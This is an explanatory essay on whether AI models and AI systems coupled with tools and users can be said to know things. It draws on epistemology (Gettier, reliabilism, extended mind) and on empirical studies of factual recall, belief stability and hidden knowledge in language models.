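# Whether AI systems know things: evaluating knowledge when AI is coupled to people and tools

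## What knowing requires and which systems might know

People commonly say that an AI assistant knows things, such as the capital of Mongolia, the side effects of a drug, or the rules of chess. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has detailed standards for when someone knows something, but philosophers developed them mostly with individual people in mind. An AI assistant's answer usually comes from several parts working together, including a trained network, the software around it, outside sources such as web pages, and the person who typed the question. Which of these knows the answer, if any, is a philosophical question, but it also matters in practice because developers judge AI by its answers and have to decide which parts to include in a test.

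A visitor to a city asks the AI assistant on her phone whether the museum is open on Monday. The assistant queries a search engine, finds the museum's page of opening hours and replies that the museum is open from ten to five. The reply is correct, and she gets in on Monday. The museum's staff clearly knew that it was open, but it is harder to say whether the web page, the search engine, the assistant or the visitor did.

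### The candidates

The smallest candidate is the language model, meaning the trained network by itself. It splits text into short units (tokens) and uses a very large set of numbers fixed by training (the weights) to predict the next token. Repeating this step many times produces a whole reply. The network carries nothing over from one run to the next, which is why *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes models as "stateless". Engineers use the term "parametric knowledge" for information that a model can supply from its weights without looking anything up, whether or not the model meets any philosopher's definition of knowing. Parametric knowledge is a poor source for a museum's opening hours, because the museum can change them after training ends.

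In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject from the outset the idea that language models know things. They object that it treats language models as agents, when they are only models. They were replying to Yildirim and Paul, who had credited language models with "instrumental knowledge" because they produce appropriate outputs.

A larger candidate is the AI system, meaning the model together with its scaffold and tools, as people use it. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all the code and configuration apart from the model, from the standing instructions the model receives before the visitor's question to the checks that run on its output. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a narrower definition that requires four things: a loop that runs the model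 repeatedly, an interface to tools, management of the text the model receives, and mechanisms that control the process while it runs. The broader definition suits the museum case better, since even a one-line instruction to answer briefly can change what the visitor reads.

A tool is anything outside the model that it can call on, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing a short passage in an agreed format, with the name of the tool and the query. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model then continues from this longer text, which now contains the museum's hours. In retrieval-augmented generation, a similar method, software fetches passages from an outside store and gives them to the model with the question, often before the model has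 produced any text. A museum could run its own chatbot this way, using a store of its notices.

The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, argues for distinguishing the bare model from the equipped system. A model with a calculator will probably get more sums right than the same model without one, so anyone who wants an arithmetic tutor has to know which of the two produced the good results. It is harder to settle where the equipped system ends. Trott asks whether it includes every web page in a search engine's index, and connects this question to the extended mind thesis, the view that an object such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) goes well beyond treating such systems as tools. It classes AI systems as "artificial epistemic agents" once they can act on the informational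 environment without continuous human input, and asks what would justify trusting them.

The museum visitor is the most ordinary candidate, since she forms beliefs and acted on this one. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) attributes the "intelligence" entirely to the humans, partly because, in one experiment, a panel of models and a panel of people responded very differently to a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle. But the visitor never saw the page of opening hours, and she may not know whether the assistant consulted one.

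Perhaps, then, the visitor and the AI know as a pair. Trott suggests that a person using a computer forms a new, coupled cognitive system with it, which exists at a particular time and place and includes only the parts that matter for the operation. The suggestion does not require the pair to have its own consciousness. Whether such a pair could know something depends partly on how we divide the credit for a joint success.

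The last candidate is an organisation. Suppose the visitor works for a tour company whose staff look up opening hours with the assistant and enter them in a schedule that the drivers follow. Perhaps no single employee has Monday's hours in mind, yet the buses arrive at the right time. People already speak of what a jury or a committee believes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a growing literature on what such group beliefs are and when they are justified.

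### Truth, belief and justification

Knowledge here means propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing how to ride a bicycle or knowing a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, in which a subject S knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p.

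The truth condition is the least controversial. If the museum is shut on Monday, nobody knows that it is open that day, however sure they feel. A claim can be true in this sense even if nobody can check it.

Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure and stronger than thinking something fairly likely. The visitor who sets off across town presumably has it, but it is less clear whether the model or the AI system does. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model's outputs, even when correct, do not come from a system that forms beliefs or weighs evidence. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, use a less demanding notion, on which a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives.

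Some philosophers reject the belief condition even for humans. Colin Radford imagined Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing. Albert correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and answers many other questions correctly. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, because his run of right answers shows that he once learned it. Opponents reply that Albert either tacitly believes the date or doesn't know it. The case is relevant to machines because a steady run of right answers is often the main evidence for judging whether a machine knows something.

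Justification is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess. If the visitor had assumed that the museum was open because she wanted to go, she would have been right by chance. Philosophers disagree about where justification comes from. Internalists hold that it depends entirely on states internal to the believer, such as the evidence she has from a clear reply on her screen and her memory of earlier replies that turned out to be right. Externalists hold that facts outside her can also matter, such as how often the assistant is right, even if she could not say how often that is.

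Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that drops the third condition. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want a count of the students who answer "Vienna". Most philosophers who accept this sense think there is also a stronger one, and disputes about knowledge are mostly about the stronger sense.

### Luck and reliable processes

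*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) persuaded most philosophers that the traditional conditions are not enough for knowledge. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not know it, because what makes it true has nothing to do with his reasons.

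A small change to the museum case gives the same result. Suppose the assistant finds an old page that lists Monday hours. The museum has since stopped opening on Mondays, but it happens to be open this Monday for a public holiday. The visitor's belief is true, and her grounds for it look as good as before.

Philosophers have spent decades looking for a further condition that would exclude such luck, but no analysis has won wide acceptance. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the search was hopeless as long as the added condition is independent of the truth of the belief. To construct a counterexample, she starts with a false belief that is justified and meets the new condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck.

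Another line of work concerns what justification is. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a view that philosophers call reliabilism. He started from ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and observed that they often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Justification on this view comes in degrees, so a person who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards away has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it from a great distance. The process need not be perfect, and the believer need not be able to defend the belief or even know that it is justified.

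Goldman's rule has two parts. A process that does not start from other beliefs, such as simple perception, must produce mostly true beliefs. Reasoning starts from other beliefs, and it cannot be expected to give true results from false premises. So reasoning must be conditionally reliable, meaning that it yields mostly true conclusions when its premises are true, and the premises must themselves be justified. Whether a belief is justified therefore depends on its whole history.

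Applying the theory to the museum case raises two difficulties that Goldman had already noticed. The first is how to describe the process. We could say that the visitor trusted an AI assistant, an AI assistant that had just searched the web, or one that had just searched the web for opening hours. Each description picks out a type of process with its own rate of success, and philosophers disagree about how to choose among them (the generality problem). The second difficulty is where the process begins. Goldman chose, "with some hesitation", to count only what goes on inside the believer's nervous system. This excludes the search engine and the model, so all that counts is how the visitor deals with the words she reads. Later reliabilists have been less strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that the justification of a belief taken from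 another person's word depends partly on how reliably that person formed it. Goldman himself extended the theory to groups in 2014, arguing that a group's belief is justified to the extent that its members' beliefs are justified and the method of combining them is conditionally reliable.

Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection to reliabilism by imagining a clairvoyant called Norman, whose power is perfectly reliable but who has no reason to think he has it. One day the power leads him to believe, with no other evidence, that the President is in New York. BonJour's intuition was that this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. A visitor who relies on an excellent assistant without any grounds for thinking it excellent is in a rather similar position, though most people have some experience of their assistants to draw on. Reliabilists have several replies,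 and some now also require the believer to have evidence.

Virtue theories of knowledge add that success must be creditable to the knower's own ability. An archer, for example, earns credit for hitting the target through skill, but not through a lucky gust of wind. In Ernest Sosa's version, a person knows something when their belief is true because of their competence.

### Three separate questions

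Discussions of what AI knows often conflate three questions: who has the knowledge, what unit a test should score, and what conclusions the score supports.

Who or what knows something depends on conditions such as belief and justification, and measurement alone may not settle whether those conditions are met. Two people could agree on every test result for the museum assistant and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

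What a test should score depends on what the tester wants to find out. A developer comparing two networks might switch off the search tool and ask each network a thousand questions about opening hours. A company about to release the assistant would leave search on. A tourist board might have a thousand visitors use the assistant and count how many arrive somewhere that is closed. None of these choices requires a view about who or what knows the opening hours, just as testing a thermometer's accuracy doesn't require supposing that it knows the temperature.

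*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes treating every reported result as a result about a whole configuration,

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where S now stands for the system, M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it operates, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. For the museum, E includes the search engine and the page of opening hours, and U is the visitor or, in the other version of the story, the tour company. A change to the commands available to the model, or to the form in which it receives feedback, can alter the result while the weights stay exactly as they were.

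*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares two clinicians to show why it matters what we choose to evaluate. One consults a general-purpose language model on its own. The other uses the same model inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, distinguishes them from the model's own synthesis, and displays conflicts between sources. This system also requires the clinician to verify and countersign each assertion before it enters the record. A test of the model alone would miss the difference between the two cases. One can accept this argument without deciding whether the knowledge in the better arrangement belongs to the clinician or to something larger.

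The tester must also decide what to examine. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* distinguishes an AI system's reply, such as a statement that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether a booking exists.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, collected results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on software problems. The model solved 23.2% of them in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different teams' reports, but neither figure measures the model alone.

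Moving from a score to a claim about knowledge requires a definition of knowledge. In a common test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues showed how much depends on the definition by asking Llama 3, a model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses do. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires all of a believer's beliefs to be consistent, but it did under a more practical definition that requires only that a belief lead mostly to correct predictions.

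The same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, and found that the two professions lean towards different definitions of knowledge. 49% of the philosophers disagreed with defining knowledge as true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Both groups were more favourable to a definition based on intellectual virtue, which 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with.

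## Whether a language model alone can know something

Most people would say that a language model knows who first walked on the Moon if it gives the right name without looking anything up. Philosophers disagree about whether the model literally knows this. Some deny that a language model can know anything, while others propose special kinds of knowledge that it could have.

### Prediction and belief

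Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model knows nothing, because it only predicts which words are likely to come next. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model returns "Neil Armstrong", she has, in Shanahan's view, really asked which words are likely to follow hers, given the enormous body of text that people have written. The model does the same thing when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where the answer depends only on the wording of a rhyme. Developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, but Shanahan thinks this only shifts the predictions towards words that the raters would approve of.

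Shanahan is willing to allow that the model knows which words follow which, but this is not the same as knowing about the world. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If they were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

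A more serious reply is that a network might, in learning to predict text well, develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. Shanahan answers that none of these mechanisms could be sensitive to truth, because the network has no way to check its words against the world or against what other speakers say. He argues that to have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to revise them in light of evidence from the world. He accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

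On the traditional analysis, the bare model fails the belief condition, so justification need not be considered. Shanahan is more open to asking whether the whole dialogue system around the model has beliefs, although for a simple system his answer is still no. A system that regularly consulted a trustworthy source and corrected itself would have a better claim to having beliefs.

Predicting words doesn't by itself show that a network has no beliefs, just as having a brain made of firing neurons doesn't show that a person has none. Shanahan's case therefore depends on the requirement about evidence. The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed, which supports him. But training adjusts those weights in response to a great deal of text that people wrote because they had observed something, and a correction in the prompt changes what the model produces next. Someone who counts these as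 indirect evidence from the world can accept Shanahan's requirement and still reject his conclusion.

### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, were more willing to attribute knowledge to language models. They defined a model's "instrumental knowledge" by a set of abilities and contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. In January 2026, Paul gave an account of instrumental knowledge closer to the traditional analysis of knowledge. It includes an instrumental form of belief, and reliable performance provides the justification.

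A model can meet these conditions, but two of them differ from the usual conditions for knowledge. Instrumental belief is less demanding than the outright belief of someone who sets off across town for a museum. Reliable performance resembles the reliable process in Goldman's theory of justification, so it faces the same generality problem. For example, a model may be very reliable on capital cities but poor on the record labels of minor bands.

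Paul also makes claims about what language models lack, some of which rest on work from 2024. The most disputed claim is that they lack models of the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence against this claim. Li and colleagues trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed its behaviour. Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of places and times inside Meta's Llama-2.

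These experiments show that a flat denial of world models is too strong, though they predate Paul's article and so don't show that models have changed since she wrote it. Freire and colleagues add that a model might not use information that researchers can read out of it. The Othello experiment largely resolves this worry, but only for one board game. It doesn't establish how much of the world a commercial model represents, or how accurately.

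### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks instead at what causes a model's answers. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. On this account, a system tacitly knows a rule when the rule describes a structure inside the system that guides its behaviour, even though nobody could read the rule directly from that structure.

A program has explicit knowledge when, for example, it retrieves a stored sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". Tacit knowledge is weaker than this but stronger than merely behaving in line with a rule. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit two rules equally well, that cats have pointy ears and that cats have slitted pupils. The correct answers alone don't show which rule, if either, describes what happens inside the network.

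Davies set three constraints. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, inputs with related meanings must lead to their outputs through a common cause. For example, one mechanism must handle every question about the Eiffel Tower's location, and another must handle every question about the Brandenburg Gate. Third, the related inputs must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism.

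Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the shared-property requirement, because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the requirement. Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, and she argues that this similarity is enough for a model to process related questions along the same path.

Her evidence for common causes comes from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the network's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They then changed some of the weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other wordings of the question and left most unrelated facts unchanged. If the network had memorised each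 sentence separately, the edit would have affected only the targeted sentence.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not reliably find where a model stores a fact.

Even if the evidence holds up, tacit knowledge may not be knowledge in the traditional sense, and Budding deliberately leaves that open. People can use their beliefs in many situations, whereas a tacit state may operate only in a narrow one, such as forming a sentence. Knowledge in the traditional sense must also be true. After the edit, GPT-J presumably had the same kind of internal structure for the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which nobody can know. Budding's account helps to explain why a model gives the same answer to many versions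 of a question, but it applies equally well when that answer is wrong.

### Judging answers without a knower

Another option is to judge the answer without making a claim about the model's mind. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) denies that language models have beliefs but treats their outputs as knowledge claims, because the outputs are presented as justified and users rely on them. If a chatbot without access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified, whatever happens inside the network.

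DeVilling wants the firmness of a claim to match the evidence behind it. The usual tests of calibration, which check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, don't measure this. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. DeVilling attributes this overconfident wording to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer a confident, complete answer to an admission of ignorance.

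This approach is practical because testers can compare claims with evidence without first agreeing on what a belief is. The verdict still depends on what they test. A model alone never has tracking data, but a system connected to the courier's records could have good reason to make the same claim.

Others object to the word "know" itself. According to Freire and colleagues, Goddu and colleagues consider it "misguided and downright dangerous" to attribute even partly human-like knowledge to these models, because doing so leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. Freire and colleagues say people tend to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds, and suggest that ordinary verbs such as "says" can strengthen this tendency. Shanahan is more relaxed about such language. People already say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this does no harm as long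 as nobody takes it literally. But such talk is much easier to take literally when it is about a language model.

The warning against saying that models "know" things could be right even if they do know some things, since a true description can still mislead people. The warning is mainly about how the word affects people, so researchers could test it by changing the word and measuring what readers expect of the system. It would be harder to settle whether models know anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over these models' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

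### Five definitions and their tests

Fierro and colleagues make the disagreement easier to work through by spelling out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. They also propose a way to test a model against most of these definitions.

| Definition | What it requires of the model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the true claim and in everything that follows from it, with no belief that contradicts it | Ask about the claim and a large sample of its consequences |
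| Justified true belief | Confidence in the true claim, and a justification that people can at least partly interpret | Measure confidence, then trace the claim to training text or check the model's reasoning |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | They recommend using another definition |
| Intellectual virtue | Belief in the true claim, caused only by an aim at truth | Trace the claim to training text and show that the model can tell that this text is reliable |
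| Successful prediction | Probable knowledge, by the true-belief standard, of the claim and its relevant consequences | Ask about a sample of relevant consequences and tolerate some errors |

The true-belief definition looks the simplest, but it relies on a strict notion of belief, which they take from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell. If $B(p)$ means that the model has high confidence in $p$ compared with the alternatives, the strict notion requires

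$$B(p), \qquad \forall q\,\big[(p \Rightarrow q) \to B(q)\big], \qquad \neg\exists q\,\big[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)\big].$$

In words, the model believes $p$, believes everything that follows from $p$, and believes nothing that rules $p$ out. Taken literally, this is far too strict, because every theorem of logic follows from any claim, so nobody could know that a museum is open without believing every theorem. A tester can check only a sample of the consequences, so passing shows only that the model is consistent on that sample.

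The predictive definition, which Fierro and colleagues base on J. L. Austin's work, avoids this by considering only relevant consequences. A model that knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also be able to say which league he plays in. The tester still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and may choose differently for a sports chatbot than for a tax adviser.

To test for justified true belief, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It listed the defining features of mammals, matched them to platypuses and noted that platypuses lack some. Because the steps were correct, Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model had a justified true belief. They recognise that someone has to verify such steps. But even a correct explanation may have played no part in producing the answer, just as a student who has memorised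 an answer can invent a good argument for it afterwards.

The definition based on intellectual virtue is the hardest to test. It should exclude beliefs that are true by luck, so the tester has to show both that the model's answer was right and why the model gave it. Fierro and colleagues suggest that research on the internal mechanisms of networks could eventually distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it, but they regard the test as an open problem. The idea of a knowledge bank, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. On its loosest reading, a model knows whatever it says, including its mistakes.

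Their survey suggests that people don't favour the definitions that are easiest to test. The predictive definition fits existing tests of language models well, but 60% of the philosophers disagreed with it, and 84% disagreed with treating knowledge as a basic notion. Justified true belief had more support, with 47% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing.

In the same survey, 54% of the philosophers thought that the language models of the time did not know things, and 11% thought that they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities in general can know things, so many of the doubts seem to be about language models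 in particular.

### Rewording and reversing the question

Many tests of parametric knowledge use a single wording. A model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". If a tester counts the fact as known because one wording produced the right answer, the score depends partly on how many wordings the tester tried.

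Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate having a fact somewhere in the weights from being able to produce it on request. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each one in several ways, with eight answers to every question. A question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. To find out whether a model "encodes" a fact, they give it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue or to answer a question about the passage. A grade above 0.5 on either task is enough. To "know" the fact, the model must score above 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions without the passage. Two ask for the fact in the order in which Wikipedia gives it, and two reverse it.

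One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model is right seven times out of eight when asked in either wording where Oasis first played, but only four times out of eight when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Its grade on the reversed question is exactly 0.5, so the model doesn't know the fact by this standard, even if it can complete the Wikipedia passage every time.

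GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they couldn't reason first. They encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Models also did worse on reversed questions, except when the questions were multiple choice, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

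These results complicate Paul's use of reliable performance as justification, because a model can be reliable when asked about a fact in one direction and unreliable when asked in the other. Calderon and colleagues resolve this by requiring success on all four questions in the set, but a person might ask about the same fact in many other ways. Someone who can't recall a name until a friend gives the first letter would also fail this kind of test, and most people would still say that she knew the name.

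### How well a belief holds up

Rewording a question tests one claim at a time. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how well a belief survives alongside other beliefs. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. This makes its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

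Their measure is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\big|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\big|}{\big|X \setminus \{P\}\big|}.$$

Here $P$ is a claim that the model believes, $X$ is the set of other statements that it either believes or is undecided about, and $t$ is the threshold for belief. The stability of $P$ is the share of statements in $X$ that leave the probability of $P$ above $t$ when the model takes them as given. If $X$ contains 200 statements and the probability of $P$ stays above $t$ for 150 of them, its stability is 0.75.

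Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. They trained it to sort statements into true, false and neither, and then applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models and three subjects, beliefs about the locations of cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for uses of medicines.

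A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues also compared beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and repeatedly challenged the models about them in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, a difference that a tester could not have predicted from the model's confidence alone.

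A stable belief can still be false, since a falsehood can fit with a model's other beliefs. The threshold can also be fairly low, because it is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as believed. With three categories, this can be little more than a third. A high score therefore shows that other statements rarely lower a belief's probability below this threshold. It could help show that a model has something like a settled belief, but it provides little evidence about whether that belief is justified.

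### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask whether models hold more factual information than they express. Rather than mark a single answer, they collect many possible answers to a question and examine how well a scoring function ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring function $S$, the degree of knowledge is

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{I}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

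where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the correct one scores higher and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the function ranks every pair correctly, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question.

A function that scores answers can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to words, or internal, using the activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal function ranks the answers better than any external one. One real example asks Gemma 2, a small model from Google, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

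| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| $K_q$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

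Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them puts "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the score is 3/8. The model does better when someone shows it an answer and asks whether it is true. The probe, in this study a classifier trained on questions about other facts, ranks all eight pairs correctly.

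Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison with three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat every external function for every model and every type of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external function. At that ratio, the probe would score 0.7 if the best external function scored 0.5. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

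In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the gain from using the probe to choose among the model's own answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to those answers wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%.

The model probably doesn't know who makes the B58 in any of the senses of knowing that philosophers have proposed. The information seems to be in the network, which is all that Shanahan means when he says that a model encodes knowledge. But the model performs badly, so it lacks Paul's instrumental knowledge, and the information apparently doesn't guide its answer, as it would if it were tacit knowledge. The probe ranks the right answer, "Volvo Buses", above the others but gives it a score of only 0.465, and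 ranking an answer first is less than most people mean by believing it.

The result may also depend on how the questions are worded. Gekhman and colleagues used only one version of each question because the experiments were already expensive. Calderon and colleagues suggest that when only a probe seems to find a fact in a model, the model might still recall it with the right prompt. Gekhman and colleagues also tested no model with more than about nine billion parameters.

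In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that don't need several steps, partly because the model produces related facts that act as cues. By default, models don't make the best use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that further training can improve this, and notes that the most helpful reasoning need not be logical or even intelligible to people.

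This makes the written reasoning a poor guide to justification. If the reasoning works by helping the model recall the answer, it may not contain the reasons that the test for justified true belief requires. It can also contain invented facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that these make a wrong final answer more likely, but some answers will still be right. A model that reaches a true answer through an invented fact is much like Smith in Gettier's example, who was right about the coins for the wrong reason.

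## When a tool or database is part of the system that knows

A museum's AI assistant has to get current opening hours from a web page or a database. If the assistant knows the hours, some of what it knows is outside its neural network. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about people since the 1990s. According to the extended mind thesis, an object such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind.

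### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. To check whether a shape will fit, a player can rotate it in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Earlier research had found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to put it in position.

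Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They thought the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her head. They concluded that if something in the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers call this the parity principle. Cognitive processes here include remembering and calculating, whether or not they are conscious. Clark and Chalmers allow that consciousness itself may stay inside the head.

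The philosopher Gertler distinguishes this argument about processing from a second, more contentious argument about beliefs. The first is relevant to an assistant's calculator and the second to its database of opening hours. The argument about beliefs matters more here because most accounts of knowledge require belief.

In the argument about beliefs, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too.

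Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since most beliefs stay in memory until they are needed. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there, even with the same brain.

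Critics often reply that before Otto looks up the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that we could also say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults her memory. We don't say this, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark thinks it explains nothing about Otto either, because he uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory.

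Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point, which is why it is there. They regard the first three features as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

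A guidebook that Otto consulted once would fail these conditions. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of them for most people, and Clark later said that Google searches on a phone fail the condition of automatic trust. The conditions only concern whether Otto has a belief, so meeting them isn't enough for knowledge.

### Does being connected make something a part?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the thesis with a riddle. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells interact closely with the muscle they cause to contract, but they aren't part of it.

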